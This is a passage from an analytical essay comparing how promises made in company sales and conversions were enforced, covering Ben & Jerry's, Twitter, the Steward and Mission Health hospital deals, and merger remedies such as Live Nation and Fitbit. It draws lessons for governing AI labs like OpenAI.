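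The arrangement broke down over politics. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and several state pension funds sold their Unilever shares. A judge in a Unilever shareholder lawsuit found that Unilever had kept operational control over whether the boycott happened (The Forward, *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*). In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee. The Ben & Jerry's board voted 5–2 to sue, with the two Unilever appointees against (Fortune, 2022). The deal had already closed, and the court refused to block it.

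The two sides settled that December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority, to pay $5 million to organizations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and to pay $20 million over ten years to a group supporting Palestinian farmers.

The settlement lasted less than two years. In November 2024 the independent directors sued again, claiming that Unilever had blocked four statements calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and had threatened to dismantle the board (Fortune (2024)). They later also accused Unilever of stopping a post criticizing Donald Trump and forcing out the chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with them. The foundation's brief quotes a Unilever executive warning Stever that the board's behavior would make a planned stock market listing "more difficult". Unilever denies censoring the company and says Stever resigned voluntarily.

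### How the board lost its majority

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept just under 20% of the shares. The brief cites a statement to investors that the governance of Ben & Jerry's would not change. Within days, Magnum adopted a new code of conduct and a nine-year term limit that counted past service. By late January six of Ben & Jerry's eight directors were gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever (Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026)).

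Magnum argued that it had removed nobody, because the directors had become "ineligible" (ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026)). The merger agreement uses that word only for members of the 2000 board who opposed the sale, and it sets no limit on how long a director can serve. Magnum has a better case on the code of conduct, because the agreement requires directors to follow Unilever's code.

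In April 2026 the directors asked for an emergency order to let them back into a board meeting, and Judge Kevin Castel refused. benjerry1, a newsletter that supports the directors, reported that he still thought Unilever had probably breached the agreement. But on 21 August he dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, mostly on the question of who was allowed to sue (Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026)).

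The agreement has only three parties: Ben & Jerry's, Unilever's American subsidiary, and a company set up to carry out the merger. Outsiders can enforce only the clauses that name them. Two longtime directors, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, could together enforce the promises on layoffs and Vermont, and Unilever had to pay their reasonable legal fees. Any director can challenge a removal. But the agreement names no outsider to enforce the clauses on the social mission and the brand, so that right belongs to Ben & Jerry's itself, which its owner controls. Castel acknowledged a tension between the board's authority and its limited power to sue, but he held that the directors' powers "do not include the right to sue" for the company, according to *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026).

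The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules. Two claims survived in full, both over missed payments under the 2022 settlement of $2.5 million to Ben & Jerry's and $2 million for the farmers. Unilever and Magnum had agreed that these claims could proceed for now.

Magnum is also in a dispute over the charitable payments. After the first ten years, the payments depend on the foundation's work being "reasonably acceptable" to Unilever and on its trustees not disparaging the company. Unilever paid more than $68 million over 24 years, by the foundation's count, then audited the foundation for the first time in 2025 and held back most of the next payment. The foundation calls the audit a pretext. In July 2026 it said its operations were at risk, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding (Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding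 restored*).

Days after the August ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation altogether. A spokeswoman said the appointments followed the merger agreement, while Cohen called them improper (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). Magnum has since accused Mittal of abusive conduct (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). She is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation. Cohen is campaigning for Magnum to sell the brand (Fortune, *They ain't got no soul*, 2026).

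The board still kept its independent majority for 25 years, a long time for such a promise. For most of that period the social mission probably helped to sell ice cream, so Unilever had little reason to fight it. The conflict began when Unilever lost investors over the mission, and was worst when the company was preparing to list the ice cream business separately, a second change of ownership that did more damage than the sale to Unilever.

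A safety board inside a lab could have the same weakness. It might have clear authority over releases but be unable to defend that authority if only the company can sue and the owner controls the company. OpenAI's agreement with California avoids this problem because a state official can go to court. DeepMind's ethics board, whose members Google never named, had less protection than the Ben & Jerry's directors, who could at least make their case in public.

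### Twitter: staff cuts and a privacy order

Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion on 27 October 2022. He told advertisers that the platform could not become a "free-for-all hellscape", and said the next day that a council with diverse views would meet before he made any major content decisions or reinstated accounts. Three weeks later he restored Donald Trump's account after a poll of users. The council never met, and nobody had a legal right to make him convene it.

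In early November Musk dismissed about half of Twitter's roughly 7,500 employees. The best figures on safety staff come from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a regulator that can legally require online platforms to answer questions about safety. In January 2024 it published the company's answers, which compare the day after the sale with 31 May 2023:

| Group | 28 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
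|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Content moderators employed directly | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Trust and safety staff in Asia and the Pacific | 111 | 61 | −45% |

The company made its deepest cuts among engineers, who build the tools that find abuse. Contract moderators, who cost much less, mostly stayed. The company also took 20% longer to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75% longer to respond to reports of hateful direct messages. Most of this would not be visible from the headline figure of 30%, which is a reason to ask labs how many safety engineers they have as well as how large their safety team is.

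The regulator also had to establish that its powers still applied after the change of company. In February 2023 it had sent Twitter a separate notice about child abuse material. Twitter then merged into a new company, X Corp., which argued that the notice did not bind it. The regulator fined X Corp. A$610,500 for an inadequate response. An Australian court rejected the company's argument in October 2024, and X Corp. lost its appeal in 2025.

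The FTC order had more effect on daily work. Twitter accepted a privacy order in 2011. In May 2022 it accepted a stricter one and paid $150 million for targeting ads with phone numbers that people had given for security. The 2022 order requires a privacy and security program, with regular independent assessments, for 20 years. The heads of privacy, security and compliance resigned within two weeks of the sale, but the order still bound the company.

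That December, Musk told staff to give outside journalists full access to Twitter's internal systems. Because of the FTC's order, security employees instead had colleagues look up material for the journalists, according to a 2024 letter to Congress from Lina Khan, then the agency's chair. X asked a federal court to end the order, and a judge refused in November 2023. X has since become part of xAI, so the order now covers a company in the same group as a frontier lab.

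The order did not protect the staff who handled abuse, because it covers only privacy and security. Twitter had joined a voluntary EU code on disinformation but left it in May 2023. Three months later, the EU's Digital Services Act, which platforms cannot leave, began to apply to Twitter. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, now called X, €120 million under that law for transparency failures.

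### What sellers bargain for

Twitter's directors could have asked Musk for commitments before they sold the company, but *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders Under the Bus* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo, 2023) reports that they got none, not even a soft pledge, to preserve the mission and values that Twitter had advertised for years. Musk's price was 38% above what the shares traded at before he disclosed his stake, which gave shareholders more than $10 billion extra. The directors used none of that gain to cushion employees who might lose their jobs.

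Twitter's merger agreement required that pay and severance be no worse for a year, but it gave employees no right to enforce this. Former staff sued for about $500 million in severance on other legal grounds, lost in the trial court, and reached a settlement in 2025.

Twitter was a Delaware corporation selling for cash, so its directors could point to the Revlon duty to seek the highest price. More than thirty states have constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees, customers and communities when they sell a company. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) tested whether directors do better by these groups when they have that freedom. It examined the terms of more than a hundred sales to private equity firms over two decades, all governed by such statutes.

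The directors bargained well for shareholders, who got a premium over the market price, and for executives, who often kept their jobs or received large payments. The directors got very little for anyone else. Most contracts put no limit on layoffs, and the few promises to communities were vague or gave the intended beneficiaries no way to enforce them. The same three researchers later examined more than 100 large acquisitions from the first 20 months of the pandemic, together worth over $700 billion, and found much the same.

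Critics reply that merger contracts may be the wrong evidence to examine. Directors can also protect employees by choosing a gentler bidder or by refusing to sell, and a sample of completed sales leaves out the refusals. The statutes might also change how directors run a company from day to day. Flammer and Kacperczyk (2016), for example, found that companies produced more patents after their states passed these laws, and suggested that employees felt more secure. Private equity firms may also be unusually unwilling to accept limits, since they plan to resell.

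These are fair objections to the claim that the statutes do nothing. They matter less for safety commitments at a lab, because a sympathetic buyer can change its mind after the sale, as Unilever did, and only a written term gives anyone grounds to object. The Ben & Jerry's sale also shows that directors can get such terms. The merger agreement counted a rival offer as superior only if it treated the company's other stakeholders at least as well.

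### Which promises lasted

| Promise | Form | Who could enforce it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter: a council before accounts return | Public posts | Nobody | Three weeks |
| WhatsApp: no change in the use of data | Public statements | Regulators, for deception or privacy violations | Two and a half years |
| WhatsApp: no ads | Public statements | Nobody directly | Eleven years |
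| Ben & Jerry's: charitable payments | Merger agreement | The company itself | 24 years; in dispute since 2025 |
| Ben & Jerry's: independent majority | Merger agreement | Individual directors, on appointments and removals | 25 years; in dispute since December 2025 |
| Twitter: privacy and security program | Government order | The FTC | Still in force, due to run until 2042 |

The written promises generally did better, and the government order is the only one that a determined owner tried and failed to escape. But the order is four years old in its present form, so it hasn't outlasted the Ben & Jerry's contract. WhatsApp's eleven years without ads show that an unenforceable promise can last if breaking it would annoy users and the owner has other income. Meta, Facebook's parent, could afford to wait, but a lab that loses billions of dollars a year might not be able to.

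These sales are a biased sample, because people remember the promises that ended in lawsuits and resignations. When Disney bought Pixar in 2006, the studio's leaders drew up a seven-page list of policies that would stay the same for five years. The list is little known outside the industry, though Pixar's co-founder Ed Catmull described it as a success in his book *Creativity, Inc.* There is no register of promises made in company sales, so nobody knows what share buyers keep.

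Comparisons within a single sale are less affected by this bias because the owner is the same. Musk ignored his own pledge about a council while his staff obeyed the FTC order, and Facebook changed WhatsApp's data policy while leaving its encryption alone. Pixar's list also had a condition, which may explain some of its success. Disney had to leave the studio's policies alone only while its films were doing well.

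## Nonprofit hospitals and insurers that became for-profit

When an American charity sells its hospitals or turns its insurance plan into a for-profit business, a state official can review the deal and demand conditions, whereas the directors of Ben & Jerry's had to bargain for theirs. These reviews are the closest precedent for what California and Delaware did at OpenAI, and some of the older conditions have expired or been disputed in court. On average, patients' death rates have not clearly changed after hospitals converted, but individual conversions have had very different results.

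### How a conversion review works

A review usually starts with a notice. North Carolina law requires a charity to tell the attorney general at least 30 days before it sells most of its property. The attorney general can extend the review by another 30 days, and the sale can't close in the meantime. Massachusetts is stricter. A large hospital sale there in 2010 needed the attorney general's support and the approval of the health department and the state's highest court.

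The reviewer then has to decide what the charity is worth. Donors and taxpayers helped build it, so a low price would give the buyer part of what they contributed. Competing bids are the best guide to its value. Without them, appraisers compare the prices of similar hospitals or estimate future profits, and the results of both methods are open to dispute.

After a nonprofit hospital is sold, the charity that ran it no longer has a hospital to run, so the proceeds normally go to a foundation with a similar purpose. Managed Care's *Health plan foundations* reports that many states require some or all of the money to stay in charitable use. California alone gained more than 20 of these foundations, with over $7 billion between them, according to *Health Philanthropy* from the USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy.

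Finally, the official may attach conditions, such as keeping the hospitals open or continuing to treat people who can't pay. Most conditions have an end date, because medicine changes and buyers won't promise to run the same services forever. The official's staff or a hired monitor checks each year whether the buyer is complying.

Payment is much easier to secure than the buyer's other promises, because the buyer has to pay before it gets the hospital but keeps or breaks them only after it takes control.

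### Blue Cross of California

Blue Cross plans began as charities meant to provide affordable health care. In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold some of WellPoint's shares to the public for $517 million. California law normally required a charity that became for-profit to give its full value to a foundation. But *WellPoint Health Networks Inc* explains that the nonprofit had not itself become for-profit, and it still owned 80% of WellPoint. In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit also moved most of its work into a company it controlled.

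WellPoint offered $100 million in charitable donations to complete the change, but Gary Mendoza, the state's commissioner of corporations, refused to approve the conversion. According to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*, he said the offer bore no relation to the value the company had built up as a charity. Regulators instead made Blue Cross dedicate its entire 80% stake in WellPoint to charity. The Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996) reported that the plan would create two charities with about $3 billion in total, roughly thirty times the first offer.

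Mendoza could hold out because WellPoint needed his approval. He also had an unusually good idea of the company's value because its shares were already publicly traded. In 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit had no public share price to use, only the prices private investors had recently paid.

The money has lasted. One of the two charities, The California Endowment, still has more than $3 billion. The other, the California Health Care Foundation, has worked for three decades on care for people with low incomes.

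The insurer became an ordinary company, and in 2004 it merged with Anthem, an insurer from Indiana. California's insurance commissioner, John Garamendi, had threatened to block the merger unless the companies put money into health coverage for poor children. WellPoint's spokesman replied that the company was looking at "an investment, not a donation" (KFF Health News' *Shareholders Approve Anthem-WellPoint Merger*). In 2010 the company, by then called Anthem Blue Cross, announced premium increases of up to 39% for some customers who bought their own insurance, but withdrew them after a public outcry.

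A nonprofit insurer might also have raised its prices, since medical costs were rising quickly. But Mendoza had bargained mainly over money, and the foundations could not control the insurer's prices. If a lab's conversion worked the same way, the public would get a rich foundation that could pay for safety research but had no say over the lab's models.

### Caritas Christi and Steward

Caritas Christi ran six Catholic hospitals in eastern Massachusetts that were struggling to stay open. In 2010 Cerberus, a New York private equity firm, proposed to buy them through a new company called Steward. Healthcare Finance News' *Massachusetts AG OKs Caritas Christi deal with provisions* put the deal at $830 million. Most of that would cover the charity's debts and pensions and pay for hospital repairs, so there was no large endowment to win, and Attorney General Martha Coakley concentrated on the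 conditions of the sale.

After a five-month investigation, she supported the sale on terms that included these:

- Steward could not sell any of the hospitals for three years.
- It could not close any of them for three years, or for five if certain financial conditions were met, as the Dorchester Reporter's *Coakley gives approval to Caritas deal* (2010) described.
- It had to protect the jobs and pensions of the system's 12,000 employees.
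- It had to preserve psychiatric and detoxification beds, which hospitals often cut because they earn little.
- The attorney general and the health department would monitor the company.

The sale took effect on 6 November 2010, so even the longest ban on closures ended in November 2015. In the last two years the protection depended on finances, so it was presumably weakest for a hospital that was losing money.

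After the first year, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office reported that Steward was "striving to meet its stated objective" but warned that one year of results was too little to predict the company's performance. The monitoring lasted only five years. Steward later spent years resisting the state's demands for its parent company's accounts, so outsiders knew less about its finances as they worsened.

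In September 2016, ten months after the last ban on closures ended, Steward agreed to a deal worth about $1.25 billion with Medical Properties Trust, a company that owns hospital buildings. Steward sold some of its Massachusetts hospital properties and mortgaged others. It kept using the buildings it had sold but now had to pay rent on them. Cerberus got its original investment back through a large dividend, and Steward used more money from Medical Properties Trust to buy hospitals in other states. By 2020 it had more than 30 hospitals. Cerberus then handed control to a group of Steward's doctors, led by the chief executive, Ralph de la Torre. According to press reports, Cerberus made a total profit of about $800 million.

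The rent was due whether or not Steward's hospitals made money, much like the debts that tempt a company's owners to gamble. As cash ran short, Steward stopped paying many of its suppliers. In October 2023 a woman died of bleeding after giving birth at St. Elizabeth's, Steward's largest hospital in Boston. The Boston Globe reported that the hospital lacked a device that could have helped stop the bleeding, because the supplier had taken back its stock over unpaid bills.

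Steward filed for bankruptcy on 6 May 2024 with about $9 billion in liabilities, of which roughly $6.6 billion was future rent. On 31 August it closed Carney Hospital in Boston, which had belonged to Caritas, and Nashoba Valley, which Steward had bought in 2011. Massachusetts rules call for 120 days' notice before a hospital closes. Steward gave about five weeks, and the bankruptcy judge allowed the closures because there was no money to keep the hospitals running.

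Massachusetts spent hundreds of millions of dollars to keep the other hospitals open until new owners could take over. It had to take St. Elizabeth's by eminent domain, a government's power to force a sale, because the parties with claims on the property would not agree on a price. Another of the six Caritas hospitals, in Norwood, had been closed since a flood in 2020, so four survived under new owners.

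Steward's defenders can fairly say that Carney might have closed in 2010 without the sale, since Caritas had few other offers, and that the hospital stayed open for 14 more years. It is also unclear how much it would have helped to keep the sale's conditions in force longer, because a ban on closing a hospital doesn't provide the money to pay its nurses, and a bankrupt company can often escape its contracts.

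Conditions on Steward's finances could have done more. If Coakley had barred Steward from selling the land, or capped payments to its owners until the hospitals were profitable, Steward would have entered the 2020s with far less rent to pay. Massachusetts seems to have reached a similar view, since a law signed in January 2025 stops the state from licensing new hospitals whose main site belongs to a real estate investment trust, the type of company that bought Steward's land. A regulator worried about a distressed lab might likewise do more for safety by requiring a minimum cash reserve than by adding a clause to the lab's safety framework.

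### Mission Health and HCA

In 2019, HCA, the largest hospital company in the United States, paid $1.5 billion for Mission Health, a nonprofit system based in Asheville, North Carolina. The money went to a new foundation, Dogwood Health Trust.

Josh Stein, then North Carolina's attorney general, had only limited power to review the sale. He concluded that the price was fair and agreed not to object if HCA accepted more protections for patients. According to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Timeline of Attorney General Josh Stein’s Oversight of HCA Healthcare* (2023), HCA promised to keep Mission's facilities open and continue critical services through 2029. The first version of the deal would have let HCA start cutting some of those services in 2024. Stein also won the right to enforce HCA's promises himself.

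The most disputed promise is that for ten years HCA "shall not discontinue the provision" of a list of services at Mission Hospital, the main hospital in Asheville. The list includes emergency, trauma and cancer care. The contract doesn't define "discontinue". The state reads the promise as requiring HCA to keep services at or above their 2019 level, while HCA says it breaks the promise only if it eliminates a service completely.

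The North Carolina Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026) describes how the gap got into the contract. In August 2018 Mission's chief executive, Ronald Paulus, asked for wording that would require services to stay generally consistent with those at signing. HCA wanted an exact list and no vague duties. Paulus conceded, telling HCA's negotiator that "if we don't trust one another, we shouldn't do the deal".

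The state noticed the problem before it approved the sale. Jennifer Harrod, a lawyer on Stein's team, told colleagues that Mission's board thought HCA had agreed to maintain services at current levels. "That's not what the APA says," she wrote, referring to the purchase agreement. Stein's office obtained other changes but left this clause unchanged. HCA now argues that the state knew what the clause meant and can't claim otherwise.

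#### The monitor

Dogwood, not the state, is responsible for checking compliance, and it hires a firm to monitor it. The first firm, Gibbins Advisers, found HCA compliant each year. In 2024 Dogwood replaced it with Affiliated Monitors, which has reported potential non-compliance three years in a row. The hospital's problems also worsened during this time, so the different findings don't show that the first firm was too lenient.

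The second firm caught a change to the hospital's policy on free care for poor patients. HCA first told the firm that nobody had changed the policy, then admitted that a revision had deleted a limit on when the hospital could place liens on patients' property. HCA said it did not use liens anyway. Gerald Coyne, who leads the monitoring, replied that the deletion would let future managers start using them, Carolina Public Press reported. HCA has since made changes, and the issue does not appear in the latest review.

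In its review of 2025, the monitor examined a program that helps injured workers return to their jobs. The program had treated nobody after 1 April. HCA said the program still existed and could restart if employers signed new contracts, but the monitor called it "functionally discontinued", according to 828newsNOW. A lab could similarly argue that a safety team still existed when it had a name and a budget line but no members.

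After a finding like this, Dogwood notifies HCA and tries to negotiate a solution. If that fails, it can ask a court to order HCA to comply, but the finding itself carries no fine. The talks have sometimes worked. For example, HCA extended its commitment to surgery at one of the smaller hospitals after discussions with Dogwood and the attorney general's office.

#### The lawsuit

In 2023 a group of cancer doctors announced that it would stop treating adults with leukemia and lymphoma at Mission Hospital, blaming a lack of staff and resources. Ambulance crews complained of long waits to hand over patients. Federal inspectors found that patients were in "immediate jeopardy", the most serious finding a hospital can receive. Stein sued HCA that December, asking the court to order it to restore emergency, trauma and cancer care to their levels before the sale.

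Both sides asked the court to decide the main questions without a trial. On 27 July 2026 Judge Julianna Theall Earp mostly refused, though she settled a few points:

- **"Discontinue."** Both readings are reasonable and the evidence conflicts, so a trial must decide. HCA's own managers had certified each year that the services were "continuously offered", which helps the state, but Paulus's emails support both sides.
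- **"Provision."** HCA argued that it only had to supply the building, equipment and staff, and that outside doctors decided whether to offer the service. Earp rejected this and held that HCA must actually make the services available.
- **Trauma care.** The contract requires care "generally consistent" with the standards for the hospital's trauma program. A former chief nurse testified that intensive care missed a staffing standard less than four times a month. Earp thought that a court could find that too often.
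- **Blood cancers.** A draft of the list had included "hematology/oncology", but the final version says only "oncology". It is unclear whether the promise covers blood cancers.
- **Ear, nose and throat surgery.** Earp dismissed the claim that HCA had to offer it around the clock.

No trial date had been set when Earp ruled (McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA*). She retired days later, and Judge Mark Davis took over the case. In October, North Carolina Health News' *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state’s authority* (2026) reported that HCA was challenging the state's power to enforce the agreement at all. State senator Julie Mayfield, who wants a nonprofit to replace HCA, called the challenge "grasping at straws".

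Delay favors HCA because its ten-year promise ends in early 2029, and the state has already spent three years in court. After that date, HCA can stop offering a service if the hospital lacks the qualified staff to provide it. The years of thin staffing that the state is complaining about could make that shortage easier to show.

HCA says it is confident that it has complied, and the hospital corrected each problem that federal inspectors found. The state may not win, and even a clear victory would bring only an order to restore services, without compensating patients who went without them in the meantime. In March 2026, while the lawsuit was pending, state health officials gave Mission permission to add 95 beds. Two competitors have appealed that decision.

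### How OpenAI's conditions compare

| | Blue Cross of California | Caritas Christi | Mission Health | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of conditions | One transfer of money and shares; the foundations have no end date | Three years, or up to five for closures | Ten years, then weaker duties | No end date |
| Precision | A stake with a market price | Clear on selling and closing hospitals; silent on later land sales | A list of services, but "discontinue" is undefined | Clear on who appoints directors; no public definition of a safety decision |
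| Who watches | Regulators, until the transfer | The attorney general and the health department, for a limited time | A foundation and the monitor it hires; the attorney general can step in | The nonprofit's board and two attorneys general |
| Cost of a breach | Regulators could withhold approval | None once the conditions had expired | A court order to comply; no fines | A court order, if an attorney general sues |

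OpenAI's conditions are clearly better than the hospitals' in that they don't expire, so OpenAI can't wait for them to end as Steward could.

The main difference is that OpenAI's nonprofit keeps the power to appoint the company's board. Mission Health changed its name after the sale and began to wind down, so the people who had relied on HCA's assurances no longer ran anything. Dogwood can complain and sue, but it can't replace an HCA manager who cuts too many nurses. OpenAI's nonprofit could remove directors who ignored safety without waiting years for a trial.

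OpenAI's nonprofit might not use that power, because doing so would reduce the value of its own stake, and most of its directors would be overruling decisions they had made on the company's board. Dogwood, by contrast, received cash, so it loses nothing if HCA has to spend more on nurses.

The Mission case also shows the risk of undefined terms. OpenAI has not publicly defined the safety decisions on which its directors must ignore profit. If OpenAI treated a product delay or a cut in testing as a business matter, the attorneys general could face a dispute like North Carolina's over "discontinue". They could ask for a written definition now, while OpenAI still needs their goodwill for a stock offering. Stein's office had its best chance to get a definition before it approved the sale, and by 2023 it could only sue.

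OpenAI's terms would partly guard against a repeat of Steward's land deal, because the nonprofit must approve any sale of material assets. But OpenAI rents much of its computing capacity, so it can take on very large fixed costs without selling anything. The published conditions don't cap those costs or require a minimum cash reserve.

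## Conditions governments attach to mergers and takeovers

State attorneys general could bargain over Mission Health and OpenAI because the sellers were charities. When an ordinary company is sold, the power to bargain usually belongs to competition authorities, which can demand conditions before they approve a merger. Britain's takeover regulator can also hold a bidder to its promises, and national security officials in several countries can set terms for a buyer they distrust.

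### Selling assets or promising good conduct

A competition authority that objects to a merger can try to stop it or accept a merger remedy. A structural remedy makes the companies sell something, such as a factory or a brand, to a buyer who will compete with them. A behavioral remedy lets them keep everything but requires or forbids certain conduct. If Google bought a rival lab, a structural remedy might make it sell one of the two chatbots, while a behavioral one might make it keep renting computing power to other labs.

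In the United States, the Justice Department and the FTC share the work of setting merger conditions. A Justice Department settlement becomes a consent decree, a court order that the company has agreed to. The FTC issues its own orders and can seek fines from companies that break them. The European Commission and the UK's CMA accept binding commitments and can also fine companies that break them. Companies agree to these conditions because they want to close the deal, so an authority has the most leverage just before closing.

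Kwoka (2018), in *Reviving Merger Control*, explains why behavioral remedies are hard to write and enforce. Authorities have to define the forbidden conduct for every situation that might arise. The company must act against its own interests, and it knows far more about its business than the officials checking on it. Competition authorities also have few staff for long-term supervision. A safety condition on an AI lab would have the same problems, and "adequate testing" is harder to define than a fair price.

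### How often remedies work

The FTC has studied its own record. Its 2017 report covers 89 orders from 2006 to 2012, and the staff used three methods:

- For 50 orders, they interviewed the merged companies, their competitors and customers, and the buyers of any assets sold, and collected sales figures.
- For 15 orders on supermarkets, pharmacies, funeral homes and health clinics, they sent the buyers questionnaires.
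- For 24 orders on drug companies, they relied mainly on information the agency already had.

In the first group, the staff counted a remedy as successful if competition stayed at its old level or returned to it within two or three years, and as a qualified success if the return took longer. By that standard more than 80% of the orders worked. Every sale of a complete, running business succeeded, but sales of selected assets succeeded only about 70% of the time. Some buyers of selected assets did not receive everything they needed or had too little time to examine the assets. The FTC (2017) concluded that its process was "generally effective".

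Kwoka accepts that asset sales have worked fairly well in the past, but he thinks the FTC study's methods were too weak to support its finding that the few behavioral remedies it covered had succeeded. The FTC was also judging its own decisions, mostly without measuring what happened to prices.

Kwoka's own research did measure prices, using published studies of past mergers. After mergers in which the companies had to sell assets, prices rose by about 5.6%, roughly as much as after mergers that authorities cleared outright. After mergers with behavioral remedies, they rose by more than 13%. But his sample contained very few behavioral remedies, and authorities may have used them in the most troublesome mergers. In *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2018), FTC economists Michael Vita and David Osinski criticized the size, construction and composition of his sample, according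 to the abstract.

Osinski (2020) identified only three studies that measured the effects of merger remedies after the fact, and all three concerned structural remedies. The case for preferring structural remedies therefore rests more on theory and individual failures than on statistics.

Structural remedies can also fail badly. When the supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway merged in 2015, the FTC made them sell 168 stores. Haggen, a chain with 18 stores, bought 146 of them and filed for bankruptcy before the end of the year. Albertsons then bought back 33 of the stores it had sold. A frontier lab would be even harder to split. A model sold without the researchers who understand it is a selected asset rather than a complete business, and few buyers could afford both the model and the team.

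### Live Nation and Ticketmaster

The best-known behavioral remedy began in 2010, when Live Nation, the world's largest concert promoter, merged with Ticketmaster, the largest ticket seller. Live Nation had just started selling tickets itself, so the merger would remove a new competitor to Ticketmaster. The merged company could also tell a concert hall to use Ticketmaster or lose Live Nation's shows.

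The Justice Department and 17 states allowed Ticketmaster and Live Nation to merge on conditions covering both the company's assets and its conduct. Ticketmaster had to license its software to AEG, the second-largest promoter, and sell Paciolan, a smaller ticketing business. For ten years, the merged company could not retaliate against a venue that chose another ticket seller. It also could not share what it learned from selling tickets with its concert promoters. The official in charge said the ban on retaliation would "keep the merged company in check".

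The Justice Department later described violations at six venues, the first soon after the decree took effect and the latest in March 2019, according to the concert industry magazine Pollstar. In most cases, Live Nation pulled shows from a venue that did not use Ticketmaster, or threatened to, as the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Brnovich Announces Settlement* explains.

In December 2019, seven months before the decree would have expired, the Justice Department and Live Nation agreed to extend it by five and a half years. The head of the department's antitrust division said in *Court Enters Judgment That Significantly Modifies and Extends Consent Decree* (2020) that Live Nation "broke the promises they made to the court and the American people." Under the new terms, threatening to withhold concerts was explicitly a violation. The terms also added an independent monitor, a compliance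 officer and an automatic penalty of $1 million per violation. That penalty was less than Live Nation's average hourly revenue in 2018, when it took in about $10.8 billion.

By May 2024 the government had given up on supervision, and the Justice Department and 30 state and district attorneys general sued Live Nation as an illegal monopoly and asked the court to break it up. They alleged that it still threatened venues and that it also used tactics the decree had not addressed, such as refusing to let artists play its amphitheaters unless they hired it as their promoter.

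Then the federal government changed its mind. On 9 March 2026, a week into the trial, the department settled on terms that let Live Nation keep Ticketmaster. The settlement extends the decree by another eight years and includes a $280 million fund for the states' claims, as reported in OPB's *Justice Department and Live Nation reach settlement over illegal monopoly case* (2026). Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, lists the other main terms:

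- Live Nation must sell 13 venues.
- Its fees at its own amphitheaters may not exceed 15%.
- New exclusive ticketing contracts may last no more than four years.

Most of the states refused to join the settlement and continued the trial. On 15 April the jury found that Live Nation had illegally monopolized ticketing at major concert venues and overcharged fans by an average of $1.72 a ticket. The acting head of the federal antitrust division, whose department had settled five weeks earlier, called the verdict "a fantastic outcome for the American people". Live Nation says it will appeal (Axios' *Live Nation and Ticketmaster lose antitrust case* (2026)).

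The federal settlement still needs a judge's approval. AEG (2026) told the court that the settlement relies on a remedy "that has already failed twice". AEG competes with Live Nation in promotion and ticketing, so it would gain from a breakup, but the department's own statements support much of AEG's account. The department answers that its deal will help artists and venues much sooner than the states' victory could (Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*). The states' trial on remedies could start in February 2027, and appeals would probably run into 2028, 18 years after the merger.

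In October, Live Nation disclosed that it had been in contact with the White House before the settlement, including a February call between its chief executive and President Trump. The states want the judge to examine those contacts. Whether or not they influenced the settlement, the Justice Department had wanted a breakup in 2024 and accepted more promises in 2026. A breakup remains possible only because the states could continue the case without the department. OpenAI's conditions have a similar safeguard because two attorneys general can enforce them separately.

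### Google's promises about Fitbit data

Google agreed in 2019 to buy Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, for $2.1 billion. The European Commission feared that records of people's heart rates, sleep and exercise would strengthen Google's lead in online advertising. In December 2020 it approved the deal after Google made commitments for ten years:

- Google will not use health data from Fitbit and similar devices to target ads at users in the European Economic Area, and will store that data separately from its advertising data.
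- Users can refuse to let other Google services use their health data.
- Other companies' health apps can still get Fitbit data free of charge if the user agrees.
- Makers of rival smartwatches keep free access to the Android features they need.

A trustee with access to Google's records and staff checks compliance and reports to the Commission. The Commission can extend the advertising commitment by up to ten years. It can also fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for breaking commitments, which for Google could mean tens of billions of dollars.

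Australia's competition authority considered similar promises that month and rejected them, because it doubted that it could monitor and enforce them. Google completed the purchase in January 2021 anyway. The Australian authority kept investigating but appears never to have sued.

Nobody has publicly shown that Google broke the European commitments, which is a better record than Live Nation's. This may be because Google gave up little by making its main promise, since it already had plenty of other data for ads. That promise is also narrow enough for engineers to build into a system, whereas any of hundreds of Live Nation managers could have made a threat over the phone. Outsiders can't confirm that Google has complied, because the trustee's reports are not public.

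The commitments also show how quickly new technology can make a precise promise inadequate. In 2020 the Commission was worried about advertising. In 2025 Google put an AI health coach into the Fitbit app, and health data is now valuable for building such products too. The advertising ban doesn't cover this use, which leaves it to users' consent and data protection law.

Fitbit is still the most encouraging competition case for AI safety, because the Commission obtained a privacy rule by showing that the same data affected competition. An authority reviewing a lab's sale could perhaps secure access for outside evaluators in the same way, if the buyer also sold testing tools. But many safety practices have no such overlap with competition.

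### Cadbury, Arm and the Takeover Panel

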